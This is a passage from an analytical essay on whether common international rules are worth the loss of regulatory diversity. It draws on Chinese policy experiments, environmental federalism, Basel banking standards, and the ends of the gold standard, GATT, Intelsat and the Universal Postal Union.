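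Making sure that the authority keeps allowing experiments is harder. *Laboratories of Autocracy* (Luo, Wang and Yang, 2026) traces Chinese policies through 3.7 million documents from 2004 to 2020. About 80 per cent of new policy ideas began with local governments, and Beijing adopted nearly a quarter of those. After 2013, the central government tightened its control. Local innovation stopped improving an official's chance of promotion, while quick compliance with central orders began to help. Local governments became twice as likely to copy central directives word for word. Some provinces with little wind built wind farms because Beijing had told them to. Luo and colleagues estimate that such mismatches cost about 400 billion yuan in lost output, and that the costs of centralisation were more than four times its benefits.

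The central government may not be the best source of experiments. *Bottom Up Institutional Change and Growth in China* reports that the first counties to adopt bottom-up reforms were typically on the political periphery, which suggests they had room to take risks because Beijing was paying less attention. In that respect, they were a little like jurisdictions outside a global regime.

But rivalry between jurisdictions doesn't always help ideas spread. Luo and colleagues found that Chinese cities were less likely to copy each other when their leaders were competing for promotion. Adoption of a policy also fell by about 40 per cent once the official who had introduced it left. Perhaps states will share evidence freely only when they have little to lose from each other's success.

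### What trials cannot replace

If the 100 states chose five members by lottery and let them use the lighter licensing rules for ten years, the results could be better evidence than an outsider's. The 101st state chose its own rules, perhaps because it had unusually good engineers or empty land for dangerous projects, so its success might not carry over to other states. A lottery largely removes that problem, although five states are a small sample. But the members would test only rules that enough of them were willing to allow, while an outsider could try something that every delegate thought absurd.

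The five states would also give the others a working alternative to copy, with a tested statute and experienced inspectors, though it would be less complete than one that had operated for decades. China's experiments lasted only 2.25 years on average, which is too short to show how rules age. If the trial ended after ten years, the five would have to return to the old rules, and their inspectors would find other work.

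A trial would be a much less reliable refuge. An engineer might move to one of the five states to build a small installation that pays for itself in three years, but nobody with a ten-year permission would build one that takes 20. People whose work the members regard as dangerous or immoral would be even worse off, because the members are unlikely to set up a trial for them.

Trials would also put little pressure on the regime. If firms moved to the five states, the governments they left would lose jobs and taxes, and might argue for lighter rules. But they might instead argue for ending the trial, an option they wouldn't have if the firms had moved to a 101st state outside the regime. Ending the trial would bring the firms home without any change to the old rules.

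## When are common rules worth the loss of diversity?

A jurisdiction outside the common rules gives other states a point of comparison and a refuge with little downside for them only if the harm its own rules permit stays inside its borders. If 100 states shared common rules and fallout from an accident in a 101st drifted abroad, the 100 would share the harm from a decision they had no part in. The 101st state would also have too little reason to prevent the accident, since it would bear only part of the damage.

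### Harm that crosses borders

In 1972, the economist Wallace Oates formalised the case for letting jurisdictions differ, in what he called the decentralisation theorem. If a policy affects only the people who live where it applies, and a central government could not provide it more cheaply, local choice is at least as good as setting one level for everyone, because each place can choose what suits it.

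In *A Reconsideration of Environmental Federalism*, Oates (2001) sorts pollution by how far its effects travel. A tonne of carbon dioxide has the same effect on the climate wherever it is emitted, so no country controls its own climate and the problem needs a global solution. Drinking water is close to the opposite extreme, and local standards suit it well. Most pollution falls in between. Rivers and winds carry it across borders, so local governments tend to allow too much of it. But the best level of control depends on who lives downwind, so a uniform standard doesn't suit it either.

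Suppose half of the 100 states value each unit of precaution at 8 and the other half at 12, and that z units cost z²/2. Without spillovers, the first group chooses 8 units and the second chooses 12, for an average net benefit of 52. A common rule of 10 units would bring 50. Now suppose that a fifth of the effect of each state's precautions spreads evenly over all the states. Each government considers only the four-fifths that benefits its own state, so the two groups cut back to 6.4 and 9.6 units, and the average net benefit falls to 49.3. The common rule still brings 50, and it is better than separate choices whenever more than a sixth of the effect spreads in this way. If the groups differed more, valuing precaution at 6 and 14, the threshold would be about 29 per cent.

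*Fiscal Federalism in the Twenty-First Century* (Agrawal, Brueckner and Brülhart, 2024) describes a model by Besley and Coate with the same pattern, in which local choice is better than central provision when spillovers are weak but worse when they are strong. But *Revisiting the “Decentralization Theorem”* (Koethenbuerger, 2007) shows that stronger spillovers do not always strengthen the case for centralising.

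States can also deal with spillovers while keeping different rules. Two countries that pollute the same lake can each agree to cut back if the other does. A deal is harder if one country is upstream, because it gains nothing from cutting back unless its neighbour pays it. Inside a country, the central government can subsidise local precautions that benefit other places, but the 100 states have no central treasury to do this.

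Economies of scale are a separate argument for common rules. If ten blocs each require their own $5 million safety test, a firm that wants to sell in all of them pays $50 million, and nine of the tests may produce no new information. But the blocs could avoid most of this waste by accepting one another's test results, even if they required different levels of safety.

### Do governments race to the bottom?

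A state's rules can affect its neighbours even when its pollution doesn't, because businesses can move. Suppose a stricter licensing condition would prevent 5 units of harm at home and cost firms 3, but would also drive a factory that pays 4 units in taxes to the state next door. The state would gain 5 and lose 7, so its government refuses. The two states together would gain 2, because the neighbour would collect the taxes that the first state lost. If every government reasons this way, all of them end up with rules that are too lax.

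In *The Subsidiarity Principle and Market Failure in Systems Competition* (1996), the German economist Hans-Werner Sinn turned this into a general objection to competition between governments. Governments are supposed to do the things that markets do badly. If they must compete for mobile people and firms, they become subject to market forces again, and the same failures recur. In one of Sinn's models, redistributive taxes act as insurance against a low income. Private insurers struggle to sell such insurance because the people most likely to claim are the keenest to buy. A generous state has the same problem if people can move, since high earners have reason to leave and people who expect to need help have reason to arrive.

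The same reasoning applies to licences. Governments license the technology partly because customers can't tell a safe installation from a dangerous one. If customers also can't tell a strict country's licence from a lax country's, firms will get licensed wherever it is cheapest. In *The New Systems Competition*, Sinn (2002) expected mobile capital to weaken national regulation and eventually not even pay for the infrastructure it uses.

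Sinn's argument holds only if governments stepped in where markets fail. But many licensing conditions may exist because established firms lobbied for them, as Olson would expect. Regulatory competition that removed those conditions would benefit people, though from the outside it would look the same as a race to the bottom.

American experience supports Sinn's prediction less than one might expect. Before 1970, states and cities were mostly responsible for controlling air pollution, and the prediction implies that they would have sacrificed clean air to attract factories. Yet by 1956 there were about 82 local programmes for controlling air pollution, and national emissions of soot and other particles had been falling since the late 1940s. Emissions of carbon monoxide and nitrogen dioxide, however, kept rising until the federal government took over. Some states later restricted pesticides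 more tightly than federal law required.

Oates also reviews studies of the 1980s, when the Reagan administration returned some environmental responsibilities to the states. List and Gerking found no sign that environmental quality suffered. Millimet found that spending on pollution control was higher than expected from earlier trends. Using data from 1977 to 1994, Fredriksson and Millimet found that states spent more when their neighbours were strict, but did not spend less when their neighbours were lax.

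This is decent evidence against a dramatic race, though it comes from a setting where one was unlikely. Voters can see and smell smoke, so a governor who accepts more of it in exchange for jobs may lose votes at the next election. Federal minimum standards also stayed in force under Reagan. The 100 states would have no such minimum, and the harm they license might be a rare accident that no voter has ever seen. Oates thought the important question was how large the distortion is compared with the harm done by imposing one standard on places that differ, and he thought there was very little evidence on that.

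### One permissive state

For some technologies, lax rules in a single state could be enough to cause disaster. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the philosopher Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white, or beneficial, and some have been grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom attributes the lack of a black ball so far to luck, and once a technology has been invented, people have no way to uninvent it.

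The vulnerable world hypothesis is that, if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop individuals from committing terrible crimes, the world can't reliably solve its worst problems of co-operation, and motives vary so widely that a few people would cause mass destruction even at great cost to themselves. Devastation here means something at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of global GDP for over a decade.

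Bostrom asks what would have happened if a nuclear bomb had needed only glass, metal and a battery. If one person in a million were willing to use such a bomb, the world would have about 8,000 such people, and a country of 10 million that declined to police the technology would have about ten. Bostrom argues that if the weapon were instead a germ that could kill billions after a single release, no state could be allowed to go without the necessary surveillance, including one that refused out of respect for privacy. A state outside the common rules, which was so useful for comparing licensing rules, would then be the main danger.

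Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that technology is pushing the world in this direction and warns against relying too heavily on governance. Even if Bostrom is right, his argument supports only the power to suppress acts that almost everyone condemns and to settle disputes between states that would otherwise end in devastation. It gives no reason to harmonise other rules. Even a severe version of global warming wouldn't require complete coverage, since the world could tolerate a few polluters who evaded the rules.

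Bostrom argues that states may act too late if they stay free of common rules until a black ball appears, because they can take decades to reach an agreement and might have only days of warning. But states that build a regime early have to write its rules before they know what the danger is, so they will probably get some of them wrong. Bostrom also concedes that a world government dominated by a bad ideology or interest group might never allow the experiments that would reveal a better way.

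Some supporters of world government argue that the world is already locked in to rivalry between states. Each state arms because the others do, a state that stopped would risk conquest, and no powerful state will hand its weapons to a common authority. The Cold War fits this description. Both superpowers accepted the risk of accidental annihilation, and Bostrom notes that getting rid of most nuclear weapons could also have saved more than ten trillion dollars. Decades of effort produced only limited disarmament.

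The rivalry between the United States and the Soviet Union counts as lock-in as defined here, because it persisted although both sides would have gained from ending it. So lock-in can also occur in a world of separate states. But this argument supports binding rules only on the weapons that drive the rivalry. During the arms race, the two countries could still run their hospitals and farms in completely different ways, and other countries could see which farms did better.

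### Ten rules or one

Most technologies aren't black balls, so states can usually afford to try several sets of rules. Is it worth the trouble?

Suppose the 100 states can't tell good licensing rules from bad ones until they try them. They could choose one set now and keep it for 50 years. Or they could form ten blocs, try a different set in each for 5 years, and then all adopt the best one for the remaining 45. The yearly net benefit of a set of rules is normally distributed with standard deviation s. The expected benefit of a set chosen now is the mean, while that of the best of ten is 1.54s higher. Let u be the extra yearly benefit of having one set of rules worldwide instead of ten.

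The trials bring 45 × 1.54s = 69.3s in better rules and give up 5u, so they are worthwhile if u is below 69.3s/5, or about 13.9s. Since s is roughly how far an ordinary set of rules falls from the average, uniformity would have to be worth nearly 14 times that to justify skipping the trials. The threshold is this high because the states live with the result nine times as long as they spend looking for it.

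The threshold depends on several assumptions:

| Assumption | Trials are better if u is below |
|---|---|
| Basic case | 13.9s |
| Two blocs instead of ten | 5.1s |
| States discount the future at 5 per cent a year | about 5s |
| Chance affects the measured results as much as quality does | 9.8s |
| Trials bring a 4.9 per cent risk of a disaster costing 1,000s | 4.1s |

The first two rows show that even a little diversity helps, since two blocs get more than a third of the benefit of ten. The fourth row shows the effect of not being able to see quality clearly. If luck varies as much as quality, the bloc that looks best is often just lucky, and the expected quality of its rules falls from 1.54s to 1.09s.

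The calculation also assumes that all the blocs copy the best rules. They may not, because by year 5 each has firms and officials with a stake in its own rules. If uniformity is worth 4s a year and the blocs will keep their separate rules for good unless they all copy the best ones, the trials are worthwhile only if the chance of everyone copying is above about 80 per cent. That is a demanding condition, given how much trouble states have coordinating.

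The last row adds the assumption that, during the trials, each bloc has a 0.1 per cent chance a year of causing a disaster that harms everyone, and that common rules from the start would have prevented it. Over five years, the chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰, or about 4.9 per cent. If the harm from a disaster would exceed about 1,420s, the trials are a mistake even if uniformity has no other benefit.

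The states would learn little about this danger from five years without a disaster, just as they would from a small haven's clean record. If they then adopted cheap rules that carried the same risk, ten blocs following them for the next 45 years would face about a 36 per cent chance of disaster. A common set of rules chosen in year 1 could also carry a hidden risk. Common rules prevent disasters only if they are cautious, and a state that wants cautious rules may have to accept that they will be expensive.

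### Who runs the trials, and who copies?

Each bloc would rather let the others run the trials. *Experimentation in Federal Systems* (Callander and Harstad, 2013) models this with two districts that can each try a policy and then copy the other's.

Suppose a trial costs 0.25 and has a one-in-three chance of producing an improvement worth 1 to each district that uses it. A district on its own would run the trial, because its expected value of 0.33 is more than the cost. If an identical neighbour is already running a trial, a second one adds something only when the first fails. Its expected value to the district is then 1/3 × 2/3, or 0.22, so the district waits for its neighbour's results. But the second trial would be worth 0.44 to the pair, since both could use the improvement.

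Callander and Harstad's more surprising result is that fairly similar districts choose policies their neighbours would dislike, even if they somewhat dislike those policies themselves, because a neighbour that can't easily copy has to run its own trial. Ideally, each district would move a little towards its neighbour's preferences, so that a success would be useful to both. Instead, the policies they try are diverse, but nobody learns much from them.

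One remedy is for a central authority to announce that it will later impose one district's policy on all of them. This tournament can encourage districts to experiment and to choose policies closer to each other's, but a district may have to give up a policy that worked. If having the same policy brings no direct benefit, the tournament can help two districts only if a trial is more likely to fail than to succeed. It can help ten only if each trial has less than a 10 per cent chance of success, because otherwise one of the others will probably succeed anyway. A large enough benefit from sharing rules would still justify harmonising.

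The timing matters because the promise of harmonisation after the trials creates a contest to win. If the authority imposed a policy before the trials, there would be no contest. The 100 states have no such authority, so a promise to harmonise in year 5 would depend on their willingness to keep it.

A fee might be easier to arrange. In the example, if a district that copied its neighbour had to pay that neighbour about 0.08, identical districts would both be willing to run trials. In Callander and Harstad's model, the right fee produces the best possible outcome without harmonisation. In *Does Government Decentralization Increase Policy Innovation?*, Koleman Strumpf is more optimistic about free-riding itself. A government that can learn from its neighbours' trials learns more by trying something different than by repeating one of theirs, so the wish to free-ride can produce useful variety.

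Copying can also go wrong when countries differ. Sharun Mukand and Dani Rodrik, in *In Search of the Holy Grail* (2005), modelled countries whose best policy depends on their circumstances. Countries in the model experiment too little because they are tempted to imitate a successful country instead of finding out what would suit them. Those very like the successful country do well by copying it, and those very different from it know they must experiment. The countries in between can do worst, because the successful country's policy looks close enough to copy but doesn't fit them well. In the ten-bloc calculation, one set of rules is best for everyone, so the calculation understates the risk of copying.

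### Banks that failed together

In bank regulation, most of the world copied one set of rules. The central bank governors of a group of rich countries created the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision in 1974. *Basel Committee on Banking Supervision in the Postcrisis International Governance* explains that the committee's standards are soft law, meaning they have no legal force, and that national laws put them into effect.

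The Committee's first accord, in July 1988, was meant to make countries' capital rules more alike. Capital is the owners' money in a bank, which absorbs losses before depositors and other creditors lose anything. The accord required capital of at least 8 per cent of a bank's assets, weighted by how risky regulators thought each type was. An ordinary company loan counted in full and a home mortgage counted for half, so $8 of capital could support $100 of company loans or $200 of mortgages. In 2001, American regulators gave top-rated mortgage-backed securities a weight of 20 per cent, which meant the same $8 could support $500 of them. The second Basel accord later took a similar approach.

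This was sensible if the weights were right, but if they were wrong, they gave banks in many countries the same reason to make the same mistake. Roberta Romano, a law professor at Yale, argues in *For Diversity in the International Regulation of Financial Institutions* that this happened before the financial crisis of 2007–08, when harmonised rules encouraged banks worldwide to follow similar strategies and the regulators' error contributed to a global crisis. Romano made the case again in a 2015 lecture, which is the subject of the Global Network for Advanced Management's *Is Making Banks Follow the Same Rules a Bad Idea?* (2015), and in *Pitfalls of Global Harmonization of Systemic Risk Regulation* (2019). Better experts wouldn't solve the problem, because finance changes too quickly for regulators to predict which innovations will prove dangerous.

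Suppose ten blocs have banking rules that each carry a 10 per cent chance of a ruinous error. With separate rules and independent errors, one bloc fails on average, and the chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion. With common rules, the average is the same, but there is a 10 per cent chance that all ten fail together. If healthy blocs can lend to a failing one, separate rules are far safer. But if one bloc's failure is enough to bring down the rest, separate rules are much worse, because the chance of at least one failure is 65 per cent rather than 10. Romano's argument therefore depends on failures being containable, while Bostrom's is about dangers that nobody could contain. Some banking failures can be contained, but a crisis in one large country can also spread to banks that followed quite different rules.

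Romano would keep the Basel standards as the default. A country that wanted to depart from them would submit its plan to other regulators for review. If they approved it, they would monitor its effects on the stability of the whole financial system and withdraw permission if the risk rose. Over time, regulators would learn which rules worked and in what circumstances, and the world's banks would be less likely to follow the same mistaken strategy.

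Not everyone blames uniformity for the crisis. Levinson (2010), in *Faulty Basel*, describes it as the failure of an ambitious experiment in financial diplomacy, whose agreements did little to protect the world economy. This raises doubts about how much international rules can do, uniform or not. Canada also complicates a simple version of Romano's argument, because it applied the Basel rules and none of its large banks failed. But Canada also capped its banks' total assets relative to their capital, and the Basel rules did not include a similar cap until the third accord, agreed after the crisis. Canada's cap looks like a good example of what Romano wants, a national departure that others could learn from.

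But different rules might not produce very different banks. Goodhart and Wagner (2012), in *Regulators should encourage more diversity in the financial system*, share Romano's worry about sameness and think the third accord neglected it. They trace the problem to the banks, though, because the largest ones operate in the same global markets and do similar things. A bank active in 50 countries may follow one strategy in all of them, whatever the local rules.

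Monitoring under Romano's plan would also be difficult. Serious banking crises may be decades apart, so a departure that made one more likely could look harmless for years. Reviewers might also have mixed motives. If a country asks to let its banks hold less capital, regulators in rival countries may refuse because their own banks would face cheaper competition, or approve in exchange for a similar favour. Still, the plan would at least require somebody to look at the results.

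Countries have copied Basel standards that may suit them badly. *Mind the gap* (Beck, Jones and Knaack, 2019) reports that a small group of regulators, mostly from advanced economies, writes the standards. Adopting them unchanged is costly and risky for poorer countries, but many regulators there are doing so anyway, partly because they worry about reputation and competition. These countries provide little useful diversity, even though no treaty obliges them to conform.

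The rich countries have been slower with the last part of the third accord, which the Committee completed in 2017. The European Union began applying most of it in January 2025, but put off the rules on trading risk until 2027. Britain postponed its version to January 2027. American regulators published a proposal in July 2023, promised to rewrite it after banks objected, and still had no final rule at the end of 2025. The British and European authorities delayed partly because they were waiting to see what the United States would do and did not want their banks to face stricter rules than American ones, and nobody designed the differences between countries as a trial.

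## How have global regimes been ended or replaced?

The Basel standards have no legal force, so a government can delay one without anyone's permission. Most global regimes rest on treaties, and many have an organisation attached. Because organisations leave records of when they opened and closed, researchers have counted how often states end them. These counts are a weaker guide to how often states give up the rules themselves.

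### How often do international organisations die?

Eilstrup-Sangiovanni found that 218 of 561 organisations had ended, and recorded how. States replaced 61 with a successor, merged 40 into other bodies, dissolved 58, let 48 lapse through disuse, and allowed only four to expire on a date set in the founding treaty. How the other seven ended is unknown. Nearly half of the 218 therefore formally passed their work to another body, and only about a fifth of the 561 ended without doing so.

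Organisations with worldwide membership were less likely than average to end. By 2015, 28 per cent of them had ended, compared with 41 per cent of regional ones. In Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's statistical model, which held size, purpose and membership rules constant, European organisations were about seven times as likely to end as global ones. But when the model counted successions and mergers as survival, the differences between regional and global organisations were no longer statistically significant. Global organisations may therefore differ from regional ones mainly because states rarely replace or merge them, either because they don't need to or because they can't agree on an alternative.

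Technical and scientific organisations were less likely to end than economic ones. When they did end, they were more often succeeded by or merged with another organisation, whereas security and economic organisations tended to dissolve or fade away. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's explanation is that states dissatisfied with a technical body still want common technical rules, but can't always reorganise the body under its own procedures.

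Ancient states apparently became more likely to fall as they aged, but international organisations show the reverse pattern. Half of those that ended did so within 20 years of their founding, and those that reached 50 were more likely to survive than younger ones. Eleven of the 24 founded before 1900 were still operating in 2015. This could be because old regimes are hard to get rid of, or because weak organisations fail early and only the sound ones reach old age.

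Many international organisations ended after political upheavals. About 29 per cent of existing organisations ended in the 1940s and 18 per cent in the 1990s, as the Cold War order broke up, but only 5 per cent in the 1980s. *The Death of Major International Organizations* (Dijkstra and Debre, 2022) found that 10 per cent of major organisations had died, against 33 per cent of minor ones. It counted an organisation as major if it had many members, was highly institutionalised or had a large staff. The Loop's *Trump’s ‘America First’ approach has targeted international institutions* reports that in a sample of 150 organisations, states had dissolved only four with large bureaucracies since 1815, and only after major shocks such as the Second World War. A decaying global regime with a large secretariat would therefore be among the kinds of organisation that states dissolve least often.

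### When the organisation dies and the rules don't

Dijkstra, Debre and Heinkelmann-Wild (2023), in *Governance abhors a vacuum*, traced what became of 26 major organisations after states closed them. They examined whether other institutions took over the organisations' legal functions and their assets, such as staff, archives and buildings. States completely dismantled only five of the 26. Other institutions fully replaced nine and took over parts of another 12. The United Nations, for instance, inherited the League of Nations' palace in Geneva and many of the ideas of League officials.

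What happens to an organisation after it ends can be hard to classify. Dijkstra and colleagues found that two standard datasets differ on the fate of a fifth of the organisations that ended. One lists the League of Nations as replaced, while the other lists it as dead because the UN Charter never mentions it. The overall death rate is 39 per cent if replaced organisations count as dead, but about 26 per cent in research that counts them as alive.

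Even the lower figure may overstate how often states give up rules, since rules can outlive their organisation. But it may also leave out cases where states keep the organisation and rewrite the rules or let them fall into disuse.

Gray (2018), in *Life, Death, or Zombie?*, used a new measure of how active international economic organisations had been since 1950 and classed about 52 per cent as alive, 10 per cent as dead and 38 per cent as "zombies", which continue to operate without making progress towards their goals. So nearly four in five of the organisations that had stopped making progress still existed. Organisations that could attract good staff and act with some independence were more likely to stay active.

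A zombie organization is not necessarily locked in. If the licensing regime's secretariat held a conference every year while all 100 states ignored its conditions, members would lose little more than their dues. Persistence is damaging when the conditions still bind, and Gray's figures don't separate those cases from the ones where members ignore the conditions.

A dormant organisation may even be worth keeping. *Operationalizing Institutional Vitality* (Gray, 2026) replaces the three classes with four states (life, stagnation, change, and decline or death) and assigns them by comparing an organisation's meetings and activities with its own past record. In this newer account, an organisation that merely keeps meeting can preserve its legal authority and memory until political conditions improve. The Arab Maghreb Union stopped convening in 1994, when Libya refused to take over the presidency,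 and started again in 2012.

### Does it matter who leaves?

Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas followed 532 organisations from 1909 to 2014 and found that, on average, an organisation was no more likely to die in the year after a member announced that it was leaving. The number of members leaving made no clear difference. Only 7 per cent of the organisations that died had had any member withdraw beforehand.

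A founding member's departure was more dangerous and raised the estimated risk about fivefold. But founders sometimes leave because an organisation has already failed. The International Tin Council lost two of its founders in 1982, when new technology was reducing demand for tin, and the council closed in 1990 after failing to keep the price up.

Surprisingly, departures by economically powerful members were associated with survival. Of the 51 organisations that lost one, only five died. The model's estimated risk of death in the year after such an exit is practically zero, which suggests that no organisation in the data died within that year. But there were only about 100 of these exits, and an organisation's average chance of dying was 0.7 per cent a year, so there would be about an even chance of seeing no deaths even if the exits had no effect. The evidence therefore shows that losing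 a powerful member is seldom fatal, but not that it is good for an organisation.

About half of the powerful states that left international organisations later rejoined them. The United States withdrew from 12 organisations between 1919 and 2011, all of which survived, and it rejoined six. In 1983, it announced that it would leave UNESCO, the UN's cultural organisation, complaining of uncontrolled spending. It returned 20 years later, saying that UNESCO had reformed. But reform has not always determined whether a state returned. When the United States left the UN's industrial development organisation in the 1990s, the organisation lost a quarter of its budget, and the remaining members cut staff and reorganised. Britain and Germany stayed because of these reforms, but the United States did not return. South Africa rejoined the UN's food organisation after apartheid, though the organisation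 had not reformed.

A larger test is under way. In January 2026, the United States announced that it would leave 66 international organisations and bodies.

### The gold standard, 1931–36

None of these counts include the gold standard, because it had no organisation. It was a shared practice in which governments promised to exchange their currencies for gold at a fixed price, which also fixed exchange rates. The First World War interrupted it. Britain restored its old gold price in 1925, and by the end of the decade more than 40 countries had joined.

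The gold standard's rules worked badly in a depression. A country losing gold had to raise interest rates and push down wages and prices, even while its firms were failing. Countries gaining gold, chiefly France and the United States, did not have to do the opposite. After 1929 the system therefore spread falling prices from one member to another.

Exporters of farm goods such as Argentina and Australia were the first to give up the gold standard. The decisive departure came on 21 September 1931, when a run on its reserves forced Britain off gold. Denmark, Norway and Sweden followed within about a week. A 1933 conference in London on stabilising currencies collapsed after President Roosevelt, who had just taken the United States off gold, refused to fix the dollar. Belgium stayed on gold until 1935, and France, Switzerland and the Netherlands until the autumn of 1936.

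*Exchange Rates and Economic Recovery in the 1930s* (Eichengreen and Sachs, 1985) compares how far ten European countries' currencies had fallen against gold by 1935 with how much their industrial production had changed since 1929. The countries that had devalued most had generally recovered furthest. Production had passed its 1929 level in Britain and Scandinavia but was still far below it in France. Devaluation made exports cheaper, lowered wages relative to prices, and let central banks cut interest rates without worrying about their gold reserves.

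Ten countries is a small sample, and the timing of their departures was not random. The countries that left gold also made some of their gains by taking export markets from those still on it. But Eichengreen and Sachs argued that leaving was not a mistake, because all countries could have recovered sooner if they had devalued together and expanded their money supplies.

A country could gain by leaving gold even if few others had left, whereas in the earlier example of states waiting for one another, a state that left shared rules alone lost more than two-thirds of what it had. Stable exchange rates were less useful once world trade had collapsed, and each departure made things harder for the countries that remained, so exits set off further exits. Leaving required no notice, ratification or vote. Countries could also look to examples outside the gold standard. Spain, which had never returned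 to gold, and China, which used silver, both had a milder start to the Depression.

Countries took five years after Britain's departure in 1931 to finish abandoning the gold standard, and much longer to agree on a replacement. In the meantime, they let their currencies float, pegged them to the pound or restricted the purchase of foreign money. Forty-four governments finally agreed on new common rules at Bretton Woods, New Hampshire, in 1944.

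### From GATT to the WTO, 1986–95

The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) took effect provisionally in 1948 and was still provisional 47 years later. Its parties developed it through eight rounds of negotiation. By the 1980s, the rich countries had two complaints. The first was that GATT covered goods but not services such as banking and telecommunications, on which their economies increasingly depended. The second was that developing countries could claim many of the benefits of special codes that few of them had signed. The rich countries had written these codes in the 1970s on matters such as subsidies and product standards, and GATT's most-favoured-nation clause required each party to give all the others the best terms it gave to any.

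Countries disagreed about whether special treatment for developing countries under GATT was a sign of decay. The rich countries called it a free ride, while many developing countries considered it fair. Changing the most-favoured-nation clause required every party's acceptance, and by 1991 developing countries made up 77 per cent of GATT's parties.

The Uruguay Round began in 1986 with an agenda that included services, investment and intellectual property. Years later, many developing countries still intended to reject the agreements on these subjects. The United States and the European Community got around this opposition without amending GATT. They put nearly everything into a single package under a new organisation, the World Trade Organization (WTO), and then withdrew from the old agreement. A country that refused the package would lose its treaty right of access to their markets.

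A variation on the earlier example shows why almost everyone followed. Suppose a country gains one unit from shared rules for each per cent of world trade they cover, and states with 60 per cent of that trade switch to new rules. A small country that finds the new rules 10 units worse gets 40 units by staying with the old ones and 50 by joining, so it joins. Once everyone has joined, it gets 90, less than the 100 it started with. The leaders, for whom the new rules are worth 30 units more, get 130. If nobody had followed, they would have got 90, so they risked losing 10 units to gain 30.

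GATT and the WTO formally make decisions by consensus among equal members. In *In the Shadow of Law or Power?*, Steinberg (2002) found that states launched trade rounds by following those rules but concluded them through power. The United States and the European Community dominated the agenda, and the results could leave some members worse off. A regime's replacement therefore does not prove that its members were locked in to rules that were bad for all of them, since a powerful minority may have replaced rules that suited most of the others.

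The WTO opened on 1 January 1995, more than eight years after the Uruguay Round began. Of GATT's 128 parties, 76 became members immediately and another 36 joined during the following year. The two agreements overlapped for a year, after which the old one ended under a decision quoted by the WTO. *One Year Cohabitation of WTO, GATT 1947* (Raghavan, 1994) reported that, in return for accepting the overlap, the United States wanted only the new rights and duties to apply between itself and other WTO members. Otherwise, those members might have invoked the old treaty, which the United States was trying to leave, against it.

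Most of the old trade rules survived the creation of the WTO. The *Agreement Establishing the World Trade Organization* kept the provisions of the 1947 agreement, as amended, under the name GATT 1994. Someone counting organisations would record that one had ended or been succeeded, but for an importer of shoes, the basic tariff rules stayed the same. The change also brought a stronger system for settling disputes and new agreements on other subjects.

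The WTO also inherited GATT's way of making decisions. GATT's text mentioned only voting, but its members came to decide by consensus in practice, according to *Decision Making in the World Trade Organization* (2005). The WTO's founding treaty includes an instruction to continue that practice whenever possible, which Vidigal (2025) quotes in *Not So Member-Driven After All*. Members may vote when they can't agree, but they hardly ever do.

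The WTO, which now has 166 members, began a general round of negotiations at Doha in 2001 and has never completed it. Members have reached narrower agreements, for example on customs procedures and fishing subsidies. In 2024, India blocked the addition of an investment agreement that more than 120 members supported. Since 2017, the United States has refused to approve new judges for the WTO's Appellate Body, which has been unable to hear cases since December 2019 and still had no judges at the start of 2026. A government that loses a dispute can therefore keep the ruling from becoming final by appealing it. More than 50 members have agreed on a substitute appeal procedure among themselves.

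The manoeuvre of 1994 would be hard to repeat. It required a group that controlled enough of world trade to make staying in the old regime unattractive, and that agreed on a replacement. The United States, the European Union and China don't agree on one.

### Intelsat, 1964–2001

Intelsat was both a regime and a business. It owned the satellites that carried international telephone calls and television, and its founding rules barred members from setting up their own regional systems. This history comes from Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), which mainly covers the early years.

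In 1964, the United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia signed interim agreements. Votes depended on each member's use of the system, initially estimated from telephone traffic, and the United States started with 60.1 per cent. New members could receive no more than 17 per cent between them, so the American share could never fall below 50.5 per cent. COMSAT, a company Congress created in 1962, managed the satellites. The Europeans considered threatening to build a rival but lacked the technology. The Americans promised to renegotiate the terms later in return for quick agreement.

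Intelsat's satellites reached every inhabited continent in 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing. The service worked, but the division of power no longer suited members other than the United States. Talks on new agreements opened that February, because the interim agreements obliged the United States to convene them. They nearly stalled over competing proposals until Japan and Australia offered a compromise. The new agreements took effect in February 1973. They capped the American vote at 40 per cent, however much the country used the system, and transferred management from COMSAT to Intelsat by 1979. They also created a procedure for setting up separate systems, although the text still referred to a single global one.

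This first replacement took four years. The next took 28, and its main cause was technology. Domestic satellites competed with Intelsat in the 1970s, and regional ones such as Eutelsat and ArabSat did so in the 1980s. In the 1990s, fibre-optic cables took much of Intelsat's telephone traffic. But an alternative had to be good as well as available. Intersputnik, a rival the Soviet Union launched in 1971, remained small.

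Competition did more damage to Intelsat because its rules required it to charge every country the same prices. When rivals forced it to cut prices in rich countries, it had to cut them in poor ones too, where it had few competitors. The rich countries lost interest in supporting it. The United States had also valued Intelsat as a way to win friends in the developing world, but that purpose faded as the Cold War ended. In 2000, Congress passed a law that would restrict Intelsat's access to the American market unless it became a private company, which it did the following year. A small intergovernmental body remained to make sure the company kept serving poorer countries.

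Intelsat is a fairly pure case of obsolescence rather than decay. The regime had worked well enough to keep a near-monopoly for over a decade. One shared system made sense when satellites were so expensive that few countries could afford their own. Once several operators could offer the service, the rule protecting a single system cost more than it saved.

### The Universal Postal Union, 2018–19

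The Universal Postal Union dates from 1874, and Eilstrup-Sangiovanni lists it among the technical organisations that outlasted the world wars. It sets the terms on which countries deliver one another's mail. These include terminal dues, which the sender's post office pays to the recipient's. Poorer countries paid lower dues, and for this purpose China still counted as one of them.

While most international mail was letters, the discount cost rich countries little. With the growth of online shopping, Chinese sellers began posting huge numbers of small packets to American customers, and the US Postal Service complained that the fees did not cover the cost of delivering them. An American shop could pay more to post a small item to the next state than a Chinese competitor paid to send one across the Pacific. The union had raised some of the fees in 2016, but not by enough to satisfy the US government.

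On 17 October 2018, the United States gave the required year's notice that it would leave the Universal Postal Union. It said it would stay if it could set its own fees for delivering mail from abroad. The union called an extraordinary congress in Geneva in September 2019, only the third in its history. Delegates rejected the Americans' preferred option, which would have let countries set their own fees at once, and then unanimously accepted a compromise. Countries that received the most mail could set their own fees, within limits, from July 2020, and others would follow in stages. The United States withdrew its notice and agreed to pay the union $40 million over five years.

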